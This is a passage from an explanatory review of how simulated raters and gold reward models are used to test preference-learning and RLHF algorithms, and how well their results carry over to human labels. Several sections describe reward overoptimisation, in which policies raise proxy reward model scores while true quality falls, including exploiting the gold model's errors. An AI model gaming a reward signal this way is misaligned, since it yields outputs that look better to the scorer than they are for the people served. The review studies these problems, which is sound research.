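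Another comparison of the raters used 100 randomly generated grid tasks and clips of three random actions. Each learner was trained on one rater's labels and assumed the rule that rater followed. The learner with regret-based labels found a near-optimal policy more often at every dataset size. This suggests that regret-based labels carry more information about which actions to take, but the comparison did not include learners that assumed the wrong rule.

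*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where the rater judges by regret but the learner assumes summed rewards. The reward it learns for each step is then the negative of that step's regret. On the grid, that is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, although the true reward is −1 for both. An agent that maximises the learned reward still walks to the goal. But the learned reward doesn't match the true one, and it would mislead an agent if the experimenter moved the goal. Whether the learner appears to have succeeded can therefore depend on whether the experimenter scores the reward or the resulting policy.

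Knox and colleagues also collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people on one such task. The regret model gave people's choices a typical probability of 57%, slightly higher than the 54% for summed reward and the 50% for guessing. A drawback of the regret model is that it assumes the rater can recognise the best behaviour. The experimenter also needs V, which is easy to compute on a small grid but has to be estimated for a robot.

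### Newer algorithms

In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) generated labels from estimated regret. They trained an agent that always succeeded at each of six Meta-World tasks, then used its value estimates to label 64-step clips. Their method, PPL, learns a policy without a separate reward model and takes into account which policy produced each clip. They compared it with P-IQL, which learns a reward first, and two other methods on four versions of each dataset.

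PPL had the highest success rate in 14 of the 24 comparisons and P-IQL in nine. With mixed-quality data and few comparisons per clip, PPL succeeded at Button Press 84% of the time, against 71% for P-IQL. On Sweep Into, PPL reached 63% and P-IQL 64%, but imitating the preferred clips reached 61%, so the more elaborate methods added little there. All these figures are the highest averages reached during training, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would if its agent had been saved at a time chosen in advance.

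Cho and colleagues also ran PPL online, where it collected its own experience. Across five Meta-World tasks, it performed about as well as PEBBLE, the best method in B-Pref's 2021 comparison. PPL used only 8.8% as many parameters as PEBBLE and had no practice period.

Other researchers have cut the number of labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from just ten comparisons labelled by an error-free simulated rater. A network trained on large collections of video converts each clip into a list of numbers, and the method matches unlabelled clips to similar labelled ones. If one unlabelled clip resembles a preferred clip and another resembles a rejected one, the method labels the first as preferred. This produces labels for thousands of further pairs without further input from the rater.

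With only ten real labels, the method outperformed earlier offline algorithms on D4RL walking tasks and Meta-World arm tasks. B-Pref's arm tasks used at least 1,000 times as many comparisons, but its agents had to start without any recorded behaviour, so the smaller number is not evidence of progress on the same problem. Results on D4RL also need to be compared with training on a constant reward, because agents may do well on some of its tasks without any preference labels.

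### More realistic mistakes

B-Pref's raters are still used. *PB$^2$* (2025), which trains a population of agents to produce more varied clips, uses the Equal rater on the grounds that people are less consistent when two behaviours look alike. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), every simulated human failing lowered the method's performance, but all the skill sets still improved after fine-tuning on 12 downstream tasks.

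Newer simulated raters make systematic mistakes. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) mixes four raters, one of which has a rationality of −1 and so tends to prefer the worse clip. On a clear-cut pair, a label from a randomly chosen rater is right only about 75% of the time. With these labels, PEBBLE's success at opening a door fell sharply. The paper's method learns a weight for each rater and gave the fourth a negative weight, which turns its answers into useful evidence. When that rater answered at random instead, its weight stayed near zero. The method needs to know which rater gave each label, which B-Pref does not record because it simulates only one rater.

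Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated raters whose chance of error depends on the clips they compare (*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*). Some of these raters err more often when the two clips are similar, and others when the robot's joints exert very different forces in the two clips. They tested RIME, a 2024 algorithm that filters out labels it classifies as wrong, at error rates of 10% to 40%. In most settings, methods without such a filter did better than RIME.

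RIME is designed for mistakes spread evenly over all pairs. A wrong label is easy to spot when one option is clearly better, but on a close pair it looks like an ordinary difference of opinion. Uneven mistakes were not always harder for RIME, though. On Walker, it handled mistakes linked to joint forces better than evenly spread ones. An algorithm tested only on B-Pref's Mistake rater, which spreads its errors evenly, may therefore seem more or less robust than it is.

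One of the new raters reverses the labels on the pairs that the learner's reward model is least certain about. This complicates comparisons between algorithms, because two algorithms with different reward models receive wrong labels on different pairs and so are no longer learning from the same rater.

### Setting the noise level directly

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) fixes the Stoc rater's problem with reward scale by multiplying the true reward by a constant chosen so that the average Bradley-Terry preference probability is 0.9. If the rewards in two pairs differ by 1 and 4, for example, the constant is about 1.4, and the rater prefers the better option 80% of the time in the first pair and 99.6% in the second. The overall error rate is 10%, the same as for B-Pref's Mistake rater, but nearly all the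 errors fall on the closer pair.

Some adjustment was necessary because the study's tasks, which cover pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic, have very different rewards. The insulin task, for example, has a penalty of 10 trillion for the patient's death. If a few pairs have enormous reward differences, the rest can be much noisier than an average probability of 0.9 suggests, so it helps to report the spread of probabilities too.

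The study's method learns the reward without running the task. A language model proposes a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition, and the rater compares imaginary outcomes described by those features. With 2,000 noisy labels, the learned rewards for the pandemic and insulin tasks ordered 86% to 97% of pairs of real outcomes the same way as the true reward (reported as rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.94). When a language model instead wrote one of the insulin rewards itself from a realistic description of the goals, that reward ordered only about 64% of pairs correctly.

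However, the labels depended partly on the test data. The true reward applies to real outcomes, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to translate it into a reward for imaginary ones. They fitted the translation to the true ranking of 500 real outcomes, then used the same 500 to score the learned reward. Fitting on one set of outcomes and scoring on another would show how much this overlap raised the results.

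## Language models trained on labels from a reward model

A simulated robot's task has a built-in reward that the experimenter can hide from the learner, but no formula scores the quality of a written answer. Researchers therefore take a reward model trained on human comparisons, freeze it, and treat its scores as the ground truth. This gold reward model labels pairs of responses in place of human annotators. The learner trains its own reward model, the proxy, on those labels without seeing the gold scores.

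*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design to study overoptimisation, in which a policy's proxy score keeps rising while its true score falls. Measuring this precisely would have required far too many human labels.

### The original experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from Ouyang and colleagues' system. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and all the models were versions of GPT-3. The policy generated two responses to each prompt, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on 90% of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

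The response with the higher gold score always won. Gao and colleagues had also tried sampling the labels, but the results were noisier. Error-free labels do not show how large a difference in reward is, so the proxies' scores implied the wrong win probabilities. The researchers had to recalibrate the scores after the experiments. They shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. They then multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant that brought its win probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's. For example, if a proxy typically predicted 98% where the gold scores implied 73%, the constant would be about one-quarter. This corrects the overall scale, but cannot fix a proxy that exaggerates small differences more than large ones.

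The experiment used two methods to optimise against each proxy. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Recalibration does not affect which response is kept. The second was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling, they used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence. The gold scores fitted these curves:

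Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Broadly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how much overoptimisation lowers it.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak score, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.) Taking α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration, the peak is at d = 2:

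| Responses per prompt, n | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Sampling beyond 147 responses per prompt makes the chosen response worse, although its proxy score continues to rise. The whole gain is gone at d = 4, which would take about 24 million responses per prompt.

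The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times d. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.15, the peak is at d = 5.3, a KL divergence of 28, and the gain is 0.79. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. The formula cannot hold very close to the initial policy, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, and larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

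Random error in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise has one-third of the gold score's variance. Choosing a response with a proxy score 1 unit higher then raises the expected gold score by 0.75. The expected gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. More labels for the initial policy's ordinary responses may do little to fix this gap in coverage.

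In these experiments, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### The effect of more comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted labels barely better than chance. Above that, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. An experiment that stopped at 1,500 labels could therefore find little difference between a good learning algorithm and a poor one. The threshold may be specific to this setup, because larger proxies did not need much less data than smaller ones to start improving, which contradicted some of the team's other findings.

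Training on new comparisons reduced the loss more than repeating the same ones. A proxy that gives each option a 50% probability has a loss of 0.693 on held-out labels. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons took the same number of training steps as the four passes, but reduced the loss to 0.655.

Collecting labels in several rounds should also help, because each new proxy learns from the current policy's responses. If the curve's constants stay the same across rounds and the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. In the reinforcement learning example, two rounds would raise the gain at d = 5.3 from 0.79 to 1.34. Gao and colleagues left testing this prediction to future work.

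### What the experimenter can no longer compute

A gold model can score any text, but its scoring rule has no short formula, unlike the reward in a bandit simulation. The model has billions of parameters, so an experimenter cannot tell by looking at them whether a proxy can represent the rule. Researchers often deliberately make the proxy much smaller than the gold model, which makes misspecification likely. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares this to the problem developers face in imitating human judgement, which is more complex than any reward model.

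The best policy also can't be computed in practice, because the exact solution requires a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens. Researchers therefore report the average gold score or the win rate against the initial policy instead of the suboptimality gap. These measures can show which of two algorithms does better, but not how close either is to the best possible result.

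The gold model also has flaws. Gao and colleagues show the responses that one proxy chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten candidates, it chose "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55. The simulation therefore treats the pothole answer as better. If a learner exploits such errors in the gold model, the experiment counts this as an improvement and cannot detect the problem.

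### Adding label noise

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with openly available models and added noise to the labels. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They trained the proxies on 46,000 prompts with two responses each, once with error-free labels and once with 25% of the labels reversed.

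They chose to reverse 25% of the labels because human annotators typically agree with one another on 60% to 75% of pairs. Two simulated raters who each independently reversed 25% of their labels would agree on 62.5% of pairs, near the bottom of that range. They would agree on 75% if each reversed only about 15%.

As a remedy, they tested an ensemble of five proxies, trained on the same labels with different random seeds. An ensemble can average the five scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose four proxies score a response at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6, while all five score another response at 1.5. Averaging ranks the first response higher, 2 to 1.5. Taking the lowest score ranks the second higher, and so does subtracting half the variance from the average, which reduces the first response's score to 0.

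For best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. Averaging still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the two cautious rules did not, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered its final score.

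These results show that an algorithm's advantage can depend heavily on label noise. However, the noise was simple, with errors equally likely on obvious and close pairs, as with B-Pref's Mistake rater.

### Exploration with fewer labels

Other researchers use gold models to test whether a learner that chooses its own comparisons needs fewer labels. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) built a rater from Google's Gemini Pro and trained it on public human comparisons. It predicted 75.5% of held-out labels on helpfulness. The learner used the much smaller Gemini Nano, which wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt. An exploration method picked two, and the rater sampled a label from the Bradley-Terry formula.

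If the rater labelled a pair twice, the two labels agreed about 62% of the time on average. Two noisy raters in Coste and colleagues' experiment agreed at almost the same rate, but here the disagreements fall mostly on close pairs. Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret the variation as disagreement among a pool of people, since one person would seldom answer the same question inconsistently.

They compared four ways of choosing the pair:

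- Passive exploration draws two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high estimated reward.
- Infomax keeps ten copies of the reward model and picks the pair on which their predicted win probabilities vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one of the ten copies at random and takes its highest-scoring response, then draws copies again until one gives a different response.

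Double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 labels, it reached the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax started well but later fell far behind, perhaps because it used labels on uncertain responses that were unlikely to be the best. In one example, the rater preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. Boltzmann exploration settled on the less preferred response, while double Thompson sampling remained uncertain long enough to correct its early mistake.

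All four methods eventually levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the learner's reward model, a small network on top of Gemini Nano's fixed features. That would be bias from misspecification. But each learner also trained on only its latest 3,200 labels, so some of the plateau may come from discarding older data. The final policy picks one of 100 candidates, so an experimenter could find the highest possible win rate by letting the rater pick. Comparing the plateau with that maximum would show how much room for improvement remained.

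*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) updated the language model that wrote the candidates throughout training, whereas the previous study kept it fixed. The learners were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which summarised Reddit posts. The rater was an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.1 that always chose the response with the higher score. The paper's method, SEA, chooses the first response by Thompson sampling, then picks the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as a learner that drew both responses from its current policy.

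The best way to explore depended on the measure. Choosing both responses by Thompson sampling gave the best responses during training, which matters if real users see them. SEA's rule produced a better final policy, which matters more when a developer pays annotators. Picking the most uncertain pair gave the worst responses during training, but a better final policy than choosing both responses by Thompson sampling.

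Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used larger models and up to 200,000 labels. Their rater was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and their learner was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each prompt, the learner wrote 16 responses and requested a label for the pair on which 100 versions of its reward model disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched an offline learner trained on 200,000.

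| Study | Rater | Learner | Comparison method | Reduction in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Pro | Gemini Nano | Random pairs, language model fixed | About 10 times |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | Pairs from the current policy | 2 to 5 times |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma, 9B | Pairs from the initial policy | More than 10 times |

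The last column depends on the comparison method. The offline learner of Asghari and colleagues collected all its labels from the initial policy, so part of the saving comes from updating the policy as labels arrive. Their online learner without special exploration also did much better than the offline one. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The team prevented this collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. They also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but could not make this competitive.

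Asghari and colleagues predict that with a million labels their method would match an offline learner with a billion, a 1,000-fold saving. This prediction is much weaker than the measured result, because a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as they tested. They extrapolated with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

where w is the win rate after n labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The curve assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%, so it leaves no room for bias. Under a Bradley-Terry rater, even the best policy has a lower ceiling unless its advantage in reward is unlimited. If its responses always beat the baseline's by 3 units of reward, its win rate would be 95%. Near such a ceiling, a small change in either curve would greatly change the predicted saving.

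### When the rater and the learner are related

The two largest savings in the table come from studies in which Google built both the rater and the learner. Gao and colleagues likewise used GPT-3 models throughout, and warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated. A learner related to the gold model may look better than it would with an unrelated one. Its features may already resemble the gold model's, so that it needs fewer labels to learn that model's preferences, as in a bandit simulation that gives the learner the correct features. Its mistakes may also coincide with the gold model's, which would hide some of the overoptimisation.

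Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues provide evidence for the second effect in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed within each size. From each language model, they trained five reward models on the same preference data with different seeds. On ordinary test pairs from two preference datasets, the accuracy of the 25 reward models of each size had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

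The models differed much more when the researchers used one of them to pick the best of several responses. Reward models from the same initial training run scored its choices considerably higher than models from other runs did, even at the largest size. When picking the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different runs chose different responses more than half the time. A gold model that came from the same initial training run as the proxy would therefore tend to overrate the proxy's choices, and the gold score would appear to peak later than it should.

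This experiment does not measure the effect of belonging to the same model family. Models in a family usually come from separate training runs, even if they share data and methods, and the runs in this study also shared data. Choosing a model from another family does not guarantee independent errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found substantial dependence between the errors of more than 350 language models, including models from different providers. The reward models from separate runs in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues also shared some errors, such as a preference for overly long summaries.

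A family advantage might partly cancel out when both algorithms in a comparison use the same learner. It could still favour exploration, which relies on the learner's estimates of its own uncertainty. Those estimates are likely to be more useful when the learner can represent the rater's rule well.

Liu and colleagues found that changing the rater can change the ranking of algorithms. With the Llama-based rater and the smallest learner, the exploration method APL learned much faster than ordinary online training, while another, XPO, improved on it only slightly. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, APL started quickly but finished behind ordinary online training, and XPO finished ahead of it. SEA did best with both raters. The change in ranking may not be due to model family alone, because GPT-4o-mini was also a chatbot answering a prompt and its answers were partly random. Some of the change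 could also be chance, since each method had only three runs and the results were more variable.

An experimenter could isolate the family effect by fitting raters from two model families to the same human data and testing learners from both families with each rater. If exploration saved more labels whenever the rater and learner came from the same family, their shared family would be the likely cause.

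### Raters who differ from one another

A single gold model gives every simulated user the same preferences. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) simulates a varied population by combining ten existing reward models. Each simulated user has ten weights that add up to 1, and the user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores. Anyone who builds such a population needs to put the scores on a common scale before adding them, or the model with the widest range will dominate the sum.

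They draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random numbers that sum to one. Its concentration setting controls how much the users differ. At 0.01, the lowest of the three values tested, the users' preferences cluster tightly around those of the ten original models. At values far above 0.1, the highest tested, the weights would be nearly equal and the users would have nearly the same preferences.

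The users choose among eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts. Leading chatbots of the time wrote the responses, so that choices would reflect taste more than obvious differences in quality. Among 1,000 simulated users, one response won a majority for only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead prompted a single reward model to judge as 500 different personas, one response won a majority for nearly 90% of them. At least five of the eight responses were each chosen by at least one user for about 60% of prompts with the mixed models and 30% with the personas. This second comparison slightly favours the mixed models because a group of 1,000 users is more likely than a group of 500 to include someone with a rare preference.

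Each user still has a consistent reward, and users differ only in ten weights. A learner with access to the ten models' scores could estimate a new user's preferences with a linear model of ten features. The benchmark is difficult because the learner has to discover the relevant differences from other users' data. An algorithm that does this well may still struggle with people whose tastes are not mixtures of a few shared ones.

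Other researchers define the differences between simulated users in words. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) has a language model play 84 users, each with two traits, such as a taste for long and formal answers. Seven categories with two opposite traits each give exactly 84 pairs of traits from different categories. Every user compares responses to the same 100 prompts, and the model makes each comparison in both orders to detect a bias towards the first or second response. The traits make the population easy to understand, but the labels now depend on how the model interprets a description. *PRISM-X* (2026) gives GPT-4o the profiles of real participants instead, so every simulated user has a human counterpart.

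## Whether results from simulated raters hold for people

An algorithm that does well with a simulated rater may do worse with people. Researchers can check this directly by training the algorithm on both kinds of label, but they often don't. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based reinforcement learning from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

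A simulation might show that an algorithm can fail, that one algorithm is better than another, or that an algorithm needs a certain number of labels. The evidence from people supports claims about failure best and claims about label counts least.

### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks using 700 human labels per task, and compared them with agents trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from an error-free script. On most tasks, the 700 human labels worked as well as somewhere between 350 and 700 scripted ones. On Atari games, 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 scripted ones.

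Results on some tasks fell well outside this range. People did better than the script at teaching a four-legged robot to walk, apparently because their instructions were to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting agent beat one trained on the true score. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

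In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the agent first imitated an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons on each of nine games. Agents trained on human labels scored clearly lower than those trained on scripted labels on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, higher on Beamrider, and about the same on most of the others. The human labellers had made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. When the researchers added random mistakes to the scripted labels at those rates, performance suffered seriously only in Montezuma's Revenge.

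The labellers' goals explain much of the rest. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the learned reward sometimes favoured dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but not preferences that the labellers share. Even so, extra human labels improved the agent's play in Pong.

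Both studies ran each human condition only once and scored every agent by the game's or task's own reward. An agent that learned exactly what its labellers wanted would score badly wherever their preferences differed from that reward. To find out how well an algorithm serves people, researchers also need people to judge the trained agents.

### A simulator checked against people

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used people for both jobs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 demonstrations and sampled two responses to each of 10,000 further instructions. Crowdworkers labelled these pairs, and so did a pool of 13 simulated raters, made by giving different prompts to three OpenAI models. The researchers replaced half of the pool's labels with coin flips, which reversed about 25% of all its labels.

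They then trained several methods on each set of labels. Simulated judges scored the models trained on simulated labels, and people scored the models trained on human labels. The score is the share of 805 instructions on which the judge preferred the model's response to that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The brackets show the change from the starting model in percentage points.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
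|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 46.8% (+10.1) | 55.1% (+10.8) |
| DPO | 46.8% (+10.1) | Not tested |
| Best of 1,024 responses | 45.0% (+8.3) | 50.7% (+6.4) |
| Expert iteration (training on best-of-n responses) | 41.9% (+5.2) | 45.7% (+1.4) |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6% (−0.1) | 37.9% (−6.4) |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human results. That figure includes four ready-made models, from GPT-4 down to an untuned LLaMA, which differ so much in quality that they are easy to rank. Without them, the correlation is 0.94 across six models, two of which did not learn from preferences. The remaining four rank in the same order in the simulated and human results, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

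The ranking of the methods carried over to people better than the sizes of their gains. Fine-tuning on preferred responses looked harmless in simulation, but with human labels and judges it lowered the win rate by 6.4 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. Expert iteration lost most of its advantage. DPO tied with PPO in simulation, but the experiment has no human result for DPO, so we don't know which of the two works better with people.

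The random label noise was important for reproducing overoptimisation. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human raters 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did (66%). Yet when the researchers used that prompt alone as the rater, win rates did not fall however hard they optimised, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. With both human labels and the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell, which is the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with a gold reward model.

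Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference partly to consistency. A person's label differed from the majority of other people's labels about 35% of the time, compared with 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. An experimenter who chose the rater that agreed most often with people would have chosen GPT-4 and missed the overoptimisation.

However, the noisy pool of simulated raters was a poor source of labels for training a model that people would use. When people judged the outputs, the PPO model trained on the pool's labels won 43% of comparisons, slightly less than the starting model. PPO won 50% with GPT-4's labels and 55% with human labels. The tuned KL penalty was also ten times as strong for human labels as for simulated ones (0.02 against 0.002), though some of that difference may reflect the scale of the learned rewards.

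### Crowd labels and scripted labels in control

The ranking of methods was much less stable in *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which collected comparisons of recorded behaviour from about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics. The study trained two kinds of reward model, a simple network that scores each time step separately and a transformer that considers the whole clip. It combined each with three standard offline reinforcement learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC). The table gives average scores on nine D4RL walking and running datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

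| Algorithm and reward model | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, simple network | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| IQL, simple network | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| CQL, simple network | 50.9 | 50.1 |

The rank correlation between scores with scripted labels and scores with crowd labels is only 0.37. The best combination with scripted labels comes fifth with crowd labels. For TD3BC, the simple network wins on seven of the nine datasets with scripted labels, but the transformer wins on seven with crowd labels. Each score averages only three runs, but a developer who chose a reward model using scripted labels would probably have chosen the wrong one for crowd labels.

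IQL's scores hardly change when crowd labels replace scripted ones. Crowd labels may be just as good for that algorithm, or the labels may matter little on these datasets, since Shin and colleagues found that a constant reward is often enough to perform well on D4RL.

Crowd labels did better than scripted ones on some other tasks. After training on 2,000 comparisons of recorded Breakout play, the agent scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted labels. Ibarz and colleagues found the opposite for the same game, although their agent collected its own experience and learned from more labels. The script may have done poorly because it counts only the points scored during a clip, while a person can also see that the agent is about to miss the ball. On three simulated driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with a hand-designed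 reward.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also compared methods using scripted and human labels. Its own method had the best average with either, but a competing method combining a transformer reward model with CQL did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones. The study concludes that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

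More recently, Luu and colleagues tested their video-based method on seven datasets with both scripted and human labels. The average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. The score changed little on most datasets, but it fell from 108 to 91 on one involving a two-legged robot. They report this comparison only for their own method, so it does not show whether using human labels would change the ranking of methods.

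The human labels in these studies are unusually consistent. *Uni-RLHF* gave its workers written standards and five examples with expert explanations, then discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold on expert-labelled pairs. On one driving task, this raised agreement with the experts to 98%. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), two other widely used collections contain only 100 or 500 pairs per dataset, labelled by specialists who followed set criteria. People who judge by their own taste may differ much more from a simulated rater.

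### Whether people choose as the models assume

The Bradley-Terry model is hard to test on most language-model datasets. Singh and Davidov showed that a test needs closed loops of comparisons, but AlpacaFarm's training data contain only two responses per instruction. MultiPref, the human dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues used, has 10,461 responses to 5,323 prompts, or about two per prompt. With so few responses, the labels for a prompt cannot reveal a cycle or provide evidence against the model.

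Preference data with loops, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, do depart from the Bradley-Terry formula. The table of search-engine clicks from dueling-bandit research is an example. Knox and colleagues tested a narrower assumption, that people follow the formula with the task's own summed reward, and found that it predicted people's preferences little better than guessing.

Noise alone can produce cycles, so they have to be counted carefully. Suppose a Bradley-Terry rater with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C answers once about each pair. The three answers form a cycle 21% of the time, even though the underlying preferences are consistent. For three equally good options, the figure is 25%. Under Bradley-Terry, however, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, while a real cycle in the preferences makes one direction more common.

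Researchers also need to know who gave each answer. In the earlier example of three groups with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, suppose a different random person answers each question. The answers form the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A 29% of the time, and the reverse cycle 3.5% of the time. If one person answers all three questions, no cycle appears. To measure cycles in individuals, researchers must therefore ask the same person about all three pairs, preferably more than once.

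No cycle affects the top choice in the sushi and search-click tables, but that is little evidence about chatbot responses or robot clips, for which the rate of cycles is still unknown.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* lists three ways in which human labels differ from its scripted ones: people give less direct feedback, label fewer examples and make noisier judgements. People could differ in all three ways and still want exactly what the script rewards. The Atari labellers wanted something else, and so did the five volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* (2025). A movement that scores well can look clumsy or indirect, and in pairs like the one the study illustrates, most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total reward, even though they could see the true total above each clip.

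If five raters each erred independently on 10% of pairs, most of them would pick the wrong clip less than 1% of the time. A wrong majority is more likely when raters share a bias, which can also happen with text. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer response 62% of the time and the response that contained a list 69% of the time. Some of those responses were surely better, but any bias towards length or lists would push many labels in the same direction. The simulated raters had similar tendencies (64% and 63%), which a rater that only reversed labels at random would not reproduce.

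People's judgements can differ from those of simulated raters without making the trained agents much worse. In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* found that people often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar true rewards. Agents trained on these ratings still performed almost as well as agents trained on simulated ratings.

Researchers can also try to make people behave more like the preference model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained some participants to judge clips by summed reward and others by regret, then collected 50 comparisons from each person. When the learning algorithm also assumed regret, labels from the regret-trained group led to near-optimal learned rewards more often than labels from a control group did. Training people to judge by summed reward gave comparatively poor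 results.

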